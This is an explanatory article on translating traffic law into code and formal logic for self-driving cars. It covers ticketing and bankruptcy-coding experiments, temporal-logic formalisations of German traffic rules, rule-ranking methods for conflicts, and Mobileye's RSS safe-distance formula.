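They give three causes. The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and may change as it learns, and people hand over more and more decisions to it. Older specifications could be incomplete because people still made the decisions they left out. A cruise control specification didn't have to mention a child standing at the kerb, because the driver would respond to her. Without a driver, the specification has to cover her, along with situations in which no safe option remains.

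Engineers can train a machine learning system on many pictures of pedestrians instead of defining a pedestrian, but the makers still have to show that the system learned the behaviour they intended, which requires them to be able to state what they intended. Burton and colleagues describe a system that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign. Vision systems have improved since 2019, but makers have to meet this requirement whatever the error rate.

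A maker can narrow the gap by giving the car less to do, though this makes the car less useful. Burton and colleagues mention cars that stay within carefully mapped districts, or that drive only on certain stretches of motorway in limited weather and never overtake. A car that never overtakes doesn't need a definition of "clear view".

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit should avoid most of these difficulties because it is numeric. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, write programs to find violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the car was a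 Toyota Prius and that the programmers had two weeks. Some had to apply the letter of the law, while others received a detailed specification that an attorney and a computer scientist had reviewed.

All the programs used the same speeds and limits, yet they issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. In their later article, Hartzog and colleagues put the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a typical driver in a one-hour trip. That route had at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

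To see how the results could differ so much, suppose a car reports its speed once a second. It drives 2 miles per hour over the limit for two minutes, drops below the limit for three seconds, then goes 2 miles per hour over again for one minute.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 180 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
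| The same, but gaps of under five seconds don't count | 1 |
| Only speeds at least 5 mph above the limit count | 0 |

The number on the sign doesn't help to choose between these. What counts as one offence rarely came up when an officer took a single reading with a speed gun and then decided whether to act on it. Practical Ethics also reports that the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

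Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between enforcing the letter of the law, by ticketing every violation, and enforcing its intent, by tolerating small ones. When asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, the programmers said no, except for one who said she would if she could build in a back door for herself.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

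The programmers in the speed-limit study had no legal training, so adding a lawyer might help. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that questions users about their debts and advises them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student who had professional legal experience.

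The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose the excerpt because it combines that vague phrase with a structure that no court disputes, which requires considering each debt separately.

Thirteen of the fifteen tools got the undisputed part wrong. One of the six teams with a law student got it right, as did one of the nine without. Several teams of computer scientists concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but kept their reading because that was what the text seemed to mean. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so that user never found out about relief from student loans.

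The law students mostly understood the statute, but the errors arose when they passed it on to the programmers. Their outlines and flowcharts often failed to specify what the program should do after a "yes" answer. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned enough about the code to write the instructions as if-then statements, and the programmer kept asking about the law.

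"Undue hardship" caused a different kind of error. Most American courts require a debtor to prove, among other things, that repayment would rule out even a "minimal" standard of living. Courts in two of the federal circuits weigh all the circumstances instead, so the right answer can depend on where the debtor lives. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, and two copied a definition written for employers from disability law. One left the phrase out, so its tool treated every student debt as permanent.

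The law students noticed the ambiguity, and five of the six mixed teams dealt with it by writing a stricter test than courts apply. Many law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line because a program can compare an income with a number, but courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, though judges allow debtors small pleasures such as a television or a pet. The sixth team's tool referred student debtors to a lawyer.

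The teams did not notice their errors. Sixteen of the nineteen computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, would also have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case.

### From tickets and debts to safety

Neither experiment involved a safety system, and the experimental setting caused some of the errors. Escher and colleagues, whose participants took about three hours on average including a warm-up task, warn against applying the results to projects with large budgets, long schedules and standardised engineering practices. The trials also took place in 2021, before programmers routinely gave such tasks to language models. An error rate of thirteen in fifteen is therefore a poor guide to how often a carmaker's braking requirement is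 wrong.

Leniency doesn't carry over well either. Police officers overlook small excesses partly because a ticket is a punishment, and a safety requirement punishes nobody. The counting problem still applies, though. If a regulator compares two fleets by violations per thousand miles, the invented drive above adds 180, 2, 1 or 0 violations to the total, depending on a choice the regulator may not know anyone made.

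The law students' habit of making a vague test precise by making it stricter could be harder to spot in safety work, because a strict rule for driving looks like caution, while a strict bankruptcy threshold visibly denies people relief. But a strict rule can also make a car stop suddenly behind a branch, which endangers whoever is following it.

For safety engineers, the most worrying finding of the bankruptcy study is probably about testing. Every team tested its tool, but a tester who shares the programmer's misreading of the law expects the wrong answer and so accepts it. Safety engineers often have a separate group do the testing, but this only helps if that group goes back to the law, because a group that works from the specification will repeat any misreading in it.

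### Coding only the clear parts

One reply is that some law is clear enough to code and programmers should stick to it. Under Harry Surden's variable determinacy thesis, as Escher and colleagues summarise it, a computer can model an area of law if officials have so little freedom that outcomes are predictable. Personal income tax is the standard example. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code that follows the law clause by clause.

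Escher and colleagues picked their statute partly to test this view, and the undisputed part of the statute met Surden's condition. Only two teams coded that part correctly, which counts against the common assumption that coding is straightforward once the law is clear. The result doesn't refute Surden, because his thesis is about what is possible rather than how often students succeed.

According to Robohub, Surden himself noted at the conference where the speed-limit study appeared that tax software involves many judgements and design decisions that the US tax authority accepts more or less unquestioned. Some of the predictability of tax law may therefore come from the authority's willingness to accept the interpretations built into the software.

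Some areas of safety law meet Surden's condition, such as the American crash tests, which use instrument readings. But the condition is mostly useful for identifying what to leave out of the code. "Careful and competent" and "unreasonable risk" fail it, and approval of a driverless car depends on those phrases.

### Drafting text and code together

The other reply is to change how people make law. Some reformers, under the name "Rules as Code", want drafters to write a rule as text and as code at the same time. McBride and Diver's *Research Study on Computational Law* places this parallel drafting in the middle of a range that runs from computers reading only the structure of a legal document to legislators writing digital-first laws in special languages.

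The method would have made California's legislators replace "immediately before" in the school-bus rule with a distance, and decide what the rule requires of a car that can't stop in time when the lights come on. These questions would have come up while people with the authority to answer them were still working on the rule. Shay and colleagues wanted something similar for speed limits. In a passage that Ars Technica quotes, they warn that interpretations can vary widely unless a legislative or law enforcement body takes precautions, such as drafting a software specification and testing it rigorously.

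However, the text and the code will sometimes conflict, and someone has to decide which prevails. If the text prevails, the code is just another interpretation of it and the congruence problem returns, though with a better starting point. If the code prevails, a court can't excuse the driver on the way to hospital unless the drafters anticipated her case.

| Obstacle | Coding only clear law | Drafting text and code together |
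|---|---|---|
| Open texture | avoids today's doubtful cases, but new ones appear | settles more cases in advance, but new ones appear |
| Vague thresholds | avoids them | removes them, since legislators choose the number |
| Evaluative words | avoids them, along with much of safety law | removes them only by turning a standard into a rule |
| Unlisted exceptions | remain | remain, though drafters may list more |
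| Purpose and common sense | still needed | still needed |
| Meaning settled by courts | mostly avoids the problem | remains wherever the text prevails |

Hartzog and colleagues would handle the remaining obstacles by keeping people in the process. A person should review any offences a machine flags and hear appeals against any penalties it issues. This suits enforcement, where a ticket can wait a week, and the review of recorded drives, including those that get neither verdict from Westhofen's paired formulas. It is much less useful to a car approaching a branch at 50 miles an hour, which has to act on the exceptions its engineers have already given it.

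Both replies also depend on some freedom to choose or rewrite the law. A company that wants its cars on German motorways has to work with the law as written, including the word "generally".

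## How much of traffic law has been written as logic?

Much of the work on translating traffic law has used Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, and much of it comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff reasoned that nobody can hold a car responsible for a collision if its maker can prove that it always obeys the rules. They formalised some motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many national codes are based. Later researchers mostly used national law, which is more concrete.

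In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, set out the method in four steps:

1. collect the legal sources, including court decisions and lawyers' advice
2. rewrite the rule in precise everyday language, including when it applies
3. define the predicates it needs
4. combine them into a temporal logic formula

The second step is needed because lawyers can check a sentence but usually can't check a formula. *Structured Natural Language for Expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving Systems* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Warwick, presents a restricted English for this purpose. Its fixed sentence patterns are meant to be readable for people and regular enough for a program to process.

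### One overtaking rule, from statute to formula

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues turned one paragraph of the StVO, § 5(4), into a running program. That paragraph requires an overtaking driver not to endanger anyone following in the left lane when pulling out, to return to the right lane as soon as possible, and not to obstruct the vehicle being overtaken.

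The first difficulty is defining "endanger". A standard legal commentary says that overtaking is prohibited if it might endanger the following vehicle in any way. But court decisions from 1954 and 1992 allow a driver to pull out even if the vehicle behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely and without a collision. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore replaced "not endangered" with a safe distance to the vehicle behind, which depends on both speeds, the reaction time and how hard each vehicle can brake. They interpreted "not obstructed" the same way.

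They then divided the manoeuvre at four moments:

- *t*₁: the car first touches the line between the lanes
- *t*₂: it is entirely in the left lane
- *t*₃: it touches the line again on its way back
- *t*₄: it is entirely in the right lane again

The predicate *begin-overtaking* is true from *t*₁ to *t*₂, *merging* is true at *t*₃, and *finish-overtaking* is true from *t*₃ to *t*₄. With two more predicates for the distances, the three duties become:

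always ( begin-overtaking implies safe-distance-behind )

always ( merging if and only if safe-to-return )

always ( finish-overtaking implies safe-distance-behind )

To compute the predicates, the program treats each vehicle as a rectangle and each lane as the area between two boundary lines. A vehicle is in a lane if all four of its corners are inside the lane and none of its edges crosses a boundary. Rizaldi and colleagues proved the main checks correct in Isabelle, a tool for writing and checking proofs, and used it to generate the monitoring code. Programming errors are therefore unlikely, but the definitions may still not match the law.

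Rizaldi and colleagues tried the monitor on one manoeuvre produced by planning software, in which a car doing 60 kilometres an hour overtakes one doing 40, with a third car behind it in the left lane. The first and third formulas held, but the second failed because the car didn't start to return at the instant returning became safe. When they weakened "if and only if" to "implies", the manoeuvre passed.

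Neither version is a good translation of "as soon as possible". The weaker one forbids returning too early but never requires returning, so a car could stay in the left lane indefinitely. The stronger one is close to impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because *merging* is true only at the moment when the return begins, while the gap normally remains safe afterwards. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest using signal temporal logic to allow a certain delay, though someone would then have to choose the number of seconds.

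Their definition of overtaking also excludes a car that pulls out, passes and never returns. The detector discards the first half of the manoeuvre, so the formula about endangering followers doesn't apply to it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* avoids this by following a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which passing a vehicle is enough to count as overtaking. Two careful translations of the same section of the StVO therefore differ on which cars are overtaking, which is another example of the congruence problem.

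### Which rules the projects covered

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the Munich work from motorways to junctions.

| Project | What it formalised | What it ran the rules on | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | three duties in one paragraph on overtaking | one planned manoeuvre | all other rules |
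| *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* | six rules for dual carriageways | recorded traffic in Germany and China | indicators, road signs, poor visibility, lane choice, right of way |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorways | nine rules | more than 2,500 recorded vehicles | roads with junctions or oncoming traffic |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, junctions | five rules | recorded and simulated traffic | pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams, police signals |
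| Westhofen and colleagues' project | 111 motorway rules, 62% of them complete | simulated traffic | about 50 of the relevant rules |
| Harper and colleagues | a few clauses of the UK Highway Code | three simulated runs and one video | advice about a driver's thinking |

According to an account of the project in the workshop proceedings of Borges and colleagues, the team implemented only a selected subset of the 111 as running checks. They wrote these checks by hand and ran them on logs from simulations.

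Coverage is best for motorways, where driving is simplest because there is no oncoming traffic and there are no traffic lights or pedestrians. But the junction study reports that in Germany in 2019, drivers who were turning, reversing or joining traffic caused 18.9% of car accidents, and mistakes about priority caused another 17.6%. Following too closely caused 16.1% and unsuitable speed 10.8%. Junction rules are therefore at least as important as motorway rules, but the published junction rules cover only encounters between motor vehicles with a clear view of each other.

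The share of a country's traffic code that has been written as logic is hard to measure because nobody agrees what counts as one rule. Harper and colleagues estimate that one rule of the Highway Code could easily need five to ten separate checks. The Code has several hundred rules, so a full translation would need thousands of checks. Researchers have formalised a large part of the law on how vehicles should move around each other on motorways, but they have barely started on the equivalent law for towns.

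### How often human drivers break the formulas

Once the rules are written as formulas, a program can check recorded traffic against them. The motorway study used a public dataset of German traffic filmed by drones, in which each vehicle is visible for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| don't brake hard without a reason | 94.9% |
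| don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| don't impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| don't stop | 100% |
| don't reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| leave a lane for emergency vehicles in a jam | 100% |
| all of these | 36.6% |

Almost two-thirds of the vehicles broke a rule within seconds, but hardly any broke more than one. If none had, the violation rates in the table would leave 34.7% of vehicles fully compliant, close to the actual 36.6%. Presumably the speeding drivers had an open road, while those following too closely were stuck behind someone.

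The three perfect scores mean little, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or got into a jam. The 99.8% is partly due to a generous threshold. A vehicle counts as impeding traffic only if it is at least 54 km/h slower than it could be, so a car doing 80 km/h on a stretch without a speed limit still complies.

The distance rule is also lenient because Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* used one second, which adds about 25 metres to the required gap at 130 kilometres an hour. With the longer reaction time, even more of the motorway drivers would have failed.

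Yet that paper reports that drivers at a German merging point were too close only about 8% of the time, and drivers at a Chinese one about 4%. These figures measure time, so they can't be compared directly with the 37% figure, which counts vehicles. As with the speeding tickets, the result depends on how the program counts. If every driver is too close for 8% of the journey, the violation rate is 8% by time and 100% by vehicle.

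Under German rules, roughly one lane change in four in both the German and Chinese recordings left too little room for the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and over 2% in the Chinese one broke the German rule on merging alternately where a lane ends.

About 90% of the vehicles recorded at junctions obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been much lower. Many drivers rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. The formula requires a car to stand within a metre of the line for three seconds, while the sign's legal description requires only that drivers stop and give way. A driver who stops completely for one second therefore breaks the formula but probably not the law.

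A high violation rate can therefore mean that drivers break the law or that the translation is wrong. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* treats a rate near 100% as a probable error in the formula and describes using the recordings to correct the predicates. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but an engineer who keeps loosening the thresholds until most drivers pass will end up describing how people drive, including habits such as tailgating, instead of what the law requires.

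### Rules about what will happen next

The formulas so far check what a vehicle has done, but much of the Highway Code concerns what a driver should work out beforehand. Under Rule 162, drivers should make sure "the road is sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. How much clear road they need depends on how they intend to overtake.

Harper and colleagues built a geometric model of the manoeuvre and calculated the distance needed for three styles of driving. They then simulated the medium style, with a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 miles per hour while another car approached at the same speed from three different distances.

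| Distance to the oncoming car at the start | What happened | Check assuming a relaxed style | Medium style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | safe pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 58 m | near miss, within 1 m | fail | fail | pass |
| 36 m | head-on collision | fail | fail | fail |

The check gives the right answers when it assumes the driving style the car was using. A tester who doesn't know the car's plan has to guess the style, and the check then fails a safe manoeuvre if the guess is cautious or passes a near miss if it is bold.

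Harper and colleagues also applied four checks to a dashboard video of a real, abandoned overtake. All four passed at first, but about six seconds in, an oncoming car emerged from a dip in the road and three failed at once. If the checks had been run only at the start, they would have approved the manoeuvre.

The formalized rules leave out clauses about the driver's reasoning altogether. Under Rule 163, for example, drivers should not assume they can simply follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Checking this clause would require a record of the car's internal decisions, because its position and speed don't reveal the assumptions behind them. No standard exists for such a record.

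A newer approach builds the forecast into the check. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that branches whenever the car has a choice, such as which lane to take, and gives a separate verdict for each branch. In its example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second approaches a fork, and a rule requires it to always stay more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle in front.

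Which vehicle is "in front" depends on which lane the car takes. In the left lane, that vehicle is also moving at 5 metres per second, so the gap never closes and the branch is safe. In the right lane, it is moving at 2 metres per second. The gap is 5.5 metres and closes at 3 metres per second, so a collision is 5.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8 seconds away and the branch fails. If the car slows to 2 metres per second, it doesn't reach the fork within two seconds, so no violation occurs.

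The checks are fast enough to run while driving, each taking at most about 23 to 61 millionths of a second with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles. But the forecasts assume that the other vehicles keep their current acceleration, so a "safe" result doesn't cover a driver who suddenly brakes. Labzhaniia and colleagues tested two illustrative rules on invented scenes, without using any statute or recorded traffic. MakSafe therefore adds a tool for rules such as 162 but doesn't yet cover any traffic law.

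### Exceptions

The German ban on passing on the right shows how quickly exceptions accumulate. A driver may pass on the right in dense traffic, in an acceleration lane, in a lane that leaves the main carriageway, and in built-up areas, except on motorways. The usual method is to write each exception into the condition:

always ( ( not dense and not acceleration-lane and not diverging-lane and ( not built-up or motorway ) ) implies not passing-on-right )

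A small mistake in the formula can seriously change the rule. Without the inner brackets, the usual reading of "and" and "or" would make the ban apply on every motorway, even in a traffic jam. Each new exception also requires editing the whole formula and checking it again.

Defeasible logic keeps the rule and its exceptions separate. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception applies, and a list of priorities determines which rule wins when two collide:

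- R1: passing on the right is forbidden
- R2: in dense traffic, passing on the right is permitted
- R2 beats R1

A conclusion follows if an applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule. Suppose R1 forbids passing, and R2, which is stronger, permits it in a traffic jam. On an open road only R1 applies, so passing is forbidden. In a jam both apply and R2 wins, so passing is permitted. To add an exception for acceleration lanes, a programmer writes R3 and "R3 beats R1" without changing the other rules. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a logic of this kind in *Traffic rule formalization for autonomous vehicle* for Queensland's overtaking rule, classifying its parts as obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

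It also gives a sensible answer when data are missing. If the car can't determine whether traffic is dense, R2 doesn't apply and the ban stands. Courts often work this way too. A person who relies on an exception usually has to show that it applies.

The logic doesn't define "dense", though. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* defines it as eight vehicles within 20 metres. The motorway study instead allows a vehicle to pass on the right, at up to 20 km/h faster, when the vehicle on the left has at least three others ahead of it in its lane travelling at no more than 60 km/h.

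### Conflicts and the parked van

Sometimes two rules conflict and the law doesn't rank them. Under the StVO, traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must take turns merging. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* points out that the regulations don't make the second rule an exception to the first. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks, and running several together to find such conflicts, though this wouldn't resolve them.

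Consider a car on a two-way street where a parked van blocks its lane and the centre line is solid. It must cross the line or wait for as long as the van stays. Suppose that it has three options:

| Option | Collisions | Seconds over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| wait for a gap, then pass | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| pass at once, into an oncoming car | 1 | 4 | 0 |

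Minimum-violation planning chooses the option that breaks the rules least when the car can't satisfy all of them. In its lexicographic form, it compares options on the most important rule first, and considers the next rule only if there is a tie. Any ranking that puts avoiding collisions first eliminates the third option. If not crossing the solid line comes second, the car waits ten minutes, and would wait even if the delay were a week. If avoiding delay comes second, the car passes, but it would also cross a solid line to save one second behind a van that was already pulling away.

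Neither ranking is what most people would want, because in a strict ranking the higher rule always wins, however badly the lower one is broken. One fix is to split the delay rule in two. "Don't stand behind an obstruction for more than a minute" ranks above the rule against crossing the line, and ordinary delay ranks below it. The car then passes a van that will stay for ten minutes and waits for one that will leave in thirty seconds. This requires the car to predict how long a van will stay, and someone has to set the one-minute limit.

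The other obvious fix is to minimize a weighted sum of violations and delay. If each second over the line counts as much as 20 seconds of delay, the total is 4 × 20 + 10 = 90 for passing and 600 for waiting, so the car passes. But *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) argues that good weights vary greatly from one situation to another and are easy to misinterpret. A weighted sum also lets enough delay outweigh a collision, unless the weight on collisions is enormous.

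Halder and colleagues keep the strict ranking but need less computation to apply it. The standard method solves one optimisation problem per rule, in order of importance, so the work grows with the number of rules. They instead round each violation to one of a few levels and join the levels into a single binary number, with the most important rule first. With four levels per rule, the line ranked second and delay third, waiting might become 00 00 11, which is 3, and passing 00 01 01, which is 5. The planner then only has to find the smallest number. Rounding weakens the ranking slightly, because if a brief touch of the line rounds down to zero, the planner chooses between waiting and passing by their delay.

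*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order, which can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Each rule has a score for how badly an outcome breaks it. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, A breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

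If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above everything else and leaves the line and delay unranked, it rules out the third option but doesn't determine which of the first two to choose. This accurately reflects cases where nobody has settled which matters more, but the car still has to choose. Halder and colleagues consider it a drawback that rulebooks can leave several incomparable solutions. Manas and colleagues describe a later version, by Xiao and colleagues, that sorts the rules into classes and ranks every class, so that any two rules are comparable.

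### Who sets the ranking?

Legislators and the people who draft official codes can settle a conflict between rules in advance by writing in an exception. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A machine applying that rule needs a definition of "clear" but no ranking of the rules. Halder and colleagues argue that writing out an exception for every combination of conflicting rules is often unmanageable, so some ranking will still be needed.

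In practice the developer usually supplies the ranking. Censi and colleagues, for example, described a method that their own company, nuTonomy, used on its cars. A ranking written by engineers determines in advance when a whole fleet will break the law, even though it looks like a technical setting. American regulators have already rejected one such decision, in the recall of the driving system programmed to roll through stop signs. Many of the human drivers in the junction recordings also rolled through, but a written policy of doing so is much harder for the authorities to overlook than one driver's rolling stop.

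A regulator could instead approve rankings or publish one, and it would help to know whether people agree on what belongs in it. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues showed annotators pairs of ways to drive through the same traffic scene and asked which they preferred. A rulebook that experts had written beforehand predicted the choices fairly well, though some statistical models trained on the answers did better. This suggests that people agree a good deal about ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that they would agree on the hard cases, and a majority's preference for crossing the line wouldn't make it lawful.

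Henry Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), a study of Dutch law, questions how much of this formalized law the car itself needs. A car has to behave lawfully, but it may not have to reason about the law. Its designers may be able to make it comply without giving it any representation of the rules, much as a lift can keep to its weight limit without a representation of the regulations. On this view, testers or regulators can use the formulas to check the car's driving, and the car can plan that driving by any method that passes.

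This removes one burden, but the checker still needs the exceptions and rankings. It also has to account for the general duty that opens the StVO, which is not to harm or endanger others, or obstruct them more than is unavoidable. The motorway study drew on that duty for its rule about making room for joining vehicles, and a court could derive further rules from it after an unusual accident. Proof that a car obeyed every formula would therefore not settle the question of blame that Rizaldi and Althoff began with.

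A carmaker also cannot avoid the formulas by training a car to imitate people and assuming it will obey the law. More than a third of the motorway drivers in the Munich study followed too closely, and a car that learned from them would probably do the same.

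## Can a phrase such as "safe distance" be replaced by a formula?

The Munich researchers' check on following distance depended on a reaction time they chose themselves, and other research groups have chosen different ones. Engineers have tried to agree on common definitions of "safe distance" for cars, "well clear" for aircraft, and contact without injury for factory robots.

### A following distance from first principles

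The best-known formula for driving comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model which they presented as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. They pointed out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, because other cars can surround it on a motorway and drive into it, so they aimed for a car that never causes one.

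RSS has five rules. A car must not run into the car in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see well. It must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so without causing another.

The formula for following distance comes from the rule about the car in front. It assumes a bad case in which the lead car brakes hard while the follower is speeding up. The follower's speed is *v*ᵣ, the lead car's speed is *v*_f, and the follower's response time is *ρ*.

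1. During the response time the follower may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to *a*. It covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *aρ*.
2. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from speed *v* stops in *v*²/2*b*. The follower therefore needs a further (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b*.
3. The lead car brakes at a rate of up to *B* and stops in *v*_f²/2*B*.

The gap at the start must be at least the follower's total distance minus the lead car's:

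*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*_f²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the formula sets the distance to zero.

This compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough if the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. After their speeds match, the lead car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

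Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower takes one second to respond and may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that second, while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower then brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is

*d* = 30 + 1.5 + 33²/8 − 30²/16 = 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 ≈ 111 metres

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 90.8 and the distance to 66 metres. Other assumptions matter about as much:

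| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 111 m |
| follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| the same, but the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² | 77 m |
| the same as the second row, but the response takes half a second | 42 m |
| the same as the second row, but the lead car stops instantly | 122 m |

The physics is the same in every row, so it can't determine which row counts as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. The follower can't know how hard the car in front can brake. If the follower's designers assume very hard braking, their car stays so far back that traffic can't flow normally. If they assume gentle braking, the lead car may brake harder than that. The paper concludes that regulators should set the values.

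Whoever sets the parameters therefore judges what is reasonable. A court would ask whether a driver kept a reasonable distance, while a regulator using RSS would ask how hard a driver may assume that the car in front will brake. The regulator's question is narrower, and measurements of real braking help to answer it. People who disagree about the answer can also calculate how much it changes the required distance in metres. But someone still has to decide how rare a case the car must be ready for.

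Once someone has chosen the values, the rule is easy to use. Manas and colleagues note that planning software can directly enforce a rule written as an inequality, such as "the gap is at least *d*".

### What the proof guarantees

RSS also requires a "proper response" when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the following car may accelerate at no more than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not move off while the gap is unsafe.

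Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car on a single lane that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. The proof starts from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, the cars can't collide. If it shrinks to the limit, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper response, which ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked version of the proof, which also covers cars approaching each other on a narrow road, where both have to brake.

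The need for a proof influenced the rules. An RSS car works out the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, as a human driver might. They leave this out because a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and speed up at the same time, and the proof would fail.

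Every such proof excludes some events. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, explicitly excludes the case where a comet hits the lead car and stops it dead. A lead car that runs into a stationary lorry also stops much faster than its brakes allow, and this happens on motorways. A car following at the RSS distance may then crash too, and under RSS it is not at fault.

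Mobileye, in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, claims that a self-driving car that applies RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true only in the model's sense of "cause", which puts the blame on whoever failed to respond properly. A court could still find the follower careless, for example if its driver could see the lorry beyond the car in front. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, report the related criticism that RSS is concerned with avoiding blame rather than accidents. The rule that a car must avoid any collision it can partly answers this criticism, because it applies even when somebody else is at fault. But the guarantee that the car will never cause an accident is still about fault, so it doesn't predict how many people will be hurt.

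### Ice, hills and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it fails when the following vehicle has better brakes than the one ahead. Weast was an engineer at Intel, which then owned Mobileye.

For example, suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind one at 20 m/s that can brake at only 3 m/s². For simplicity, the follower holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 30 + 56.3 − 66.7 ≈ 20 metres. In the first second the follower gains 11.5 metres on the lead car, and it gains another 16.9 before their speeds are equal, so it actually needs about 28 metres. With only 20, it would hit the lead car while both were still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's. The original proof excludes this case by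 assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, and Koopman and colleagues add a second formula to cover it.

Their other objections concern the formula's inputs. A lead car may have upgraded brakes or grippier tyres, and the follower's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance. So does a bend, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the lead car could brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

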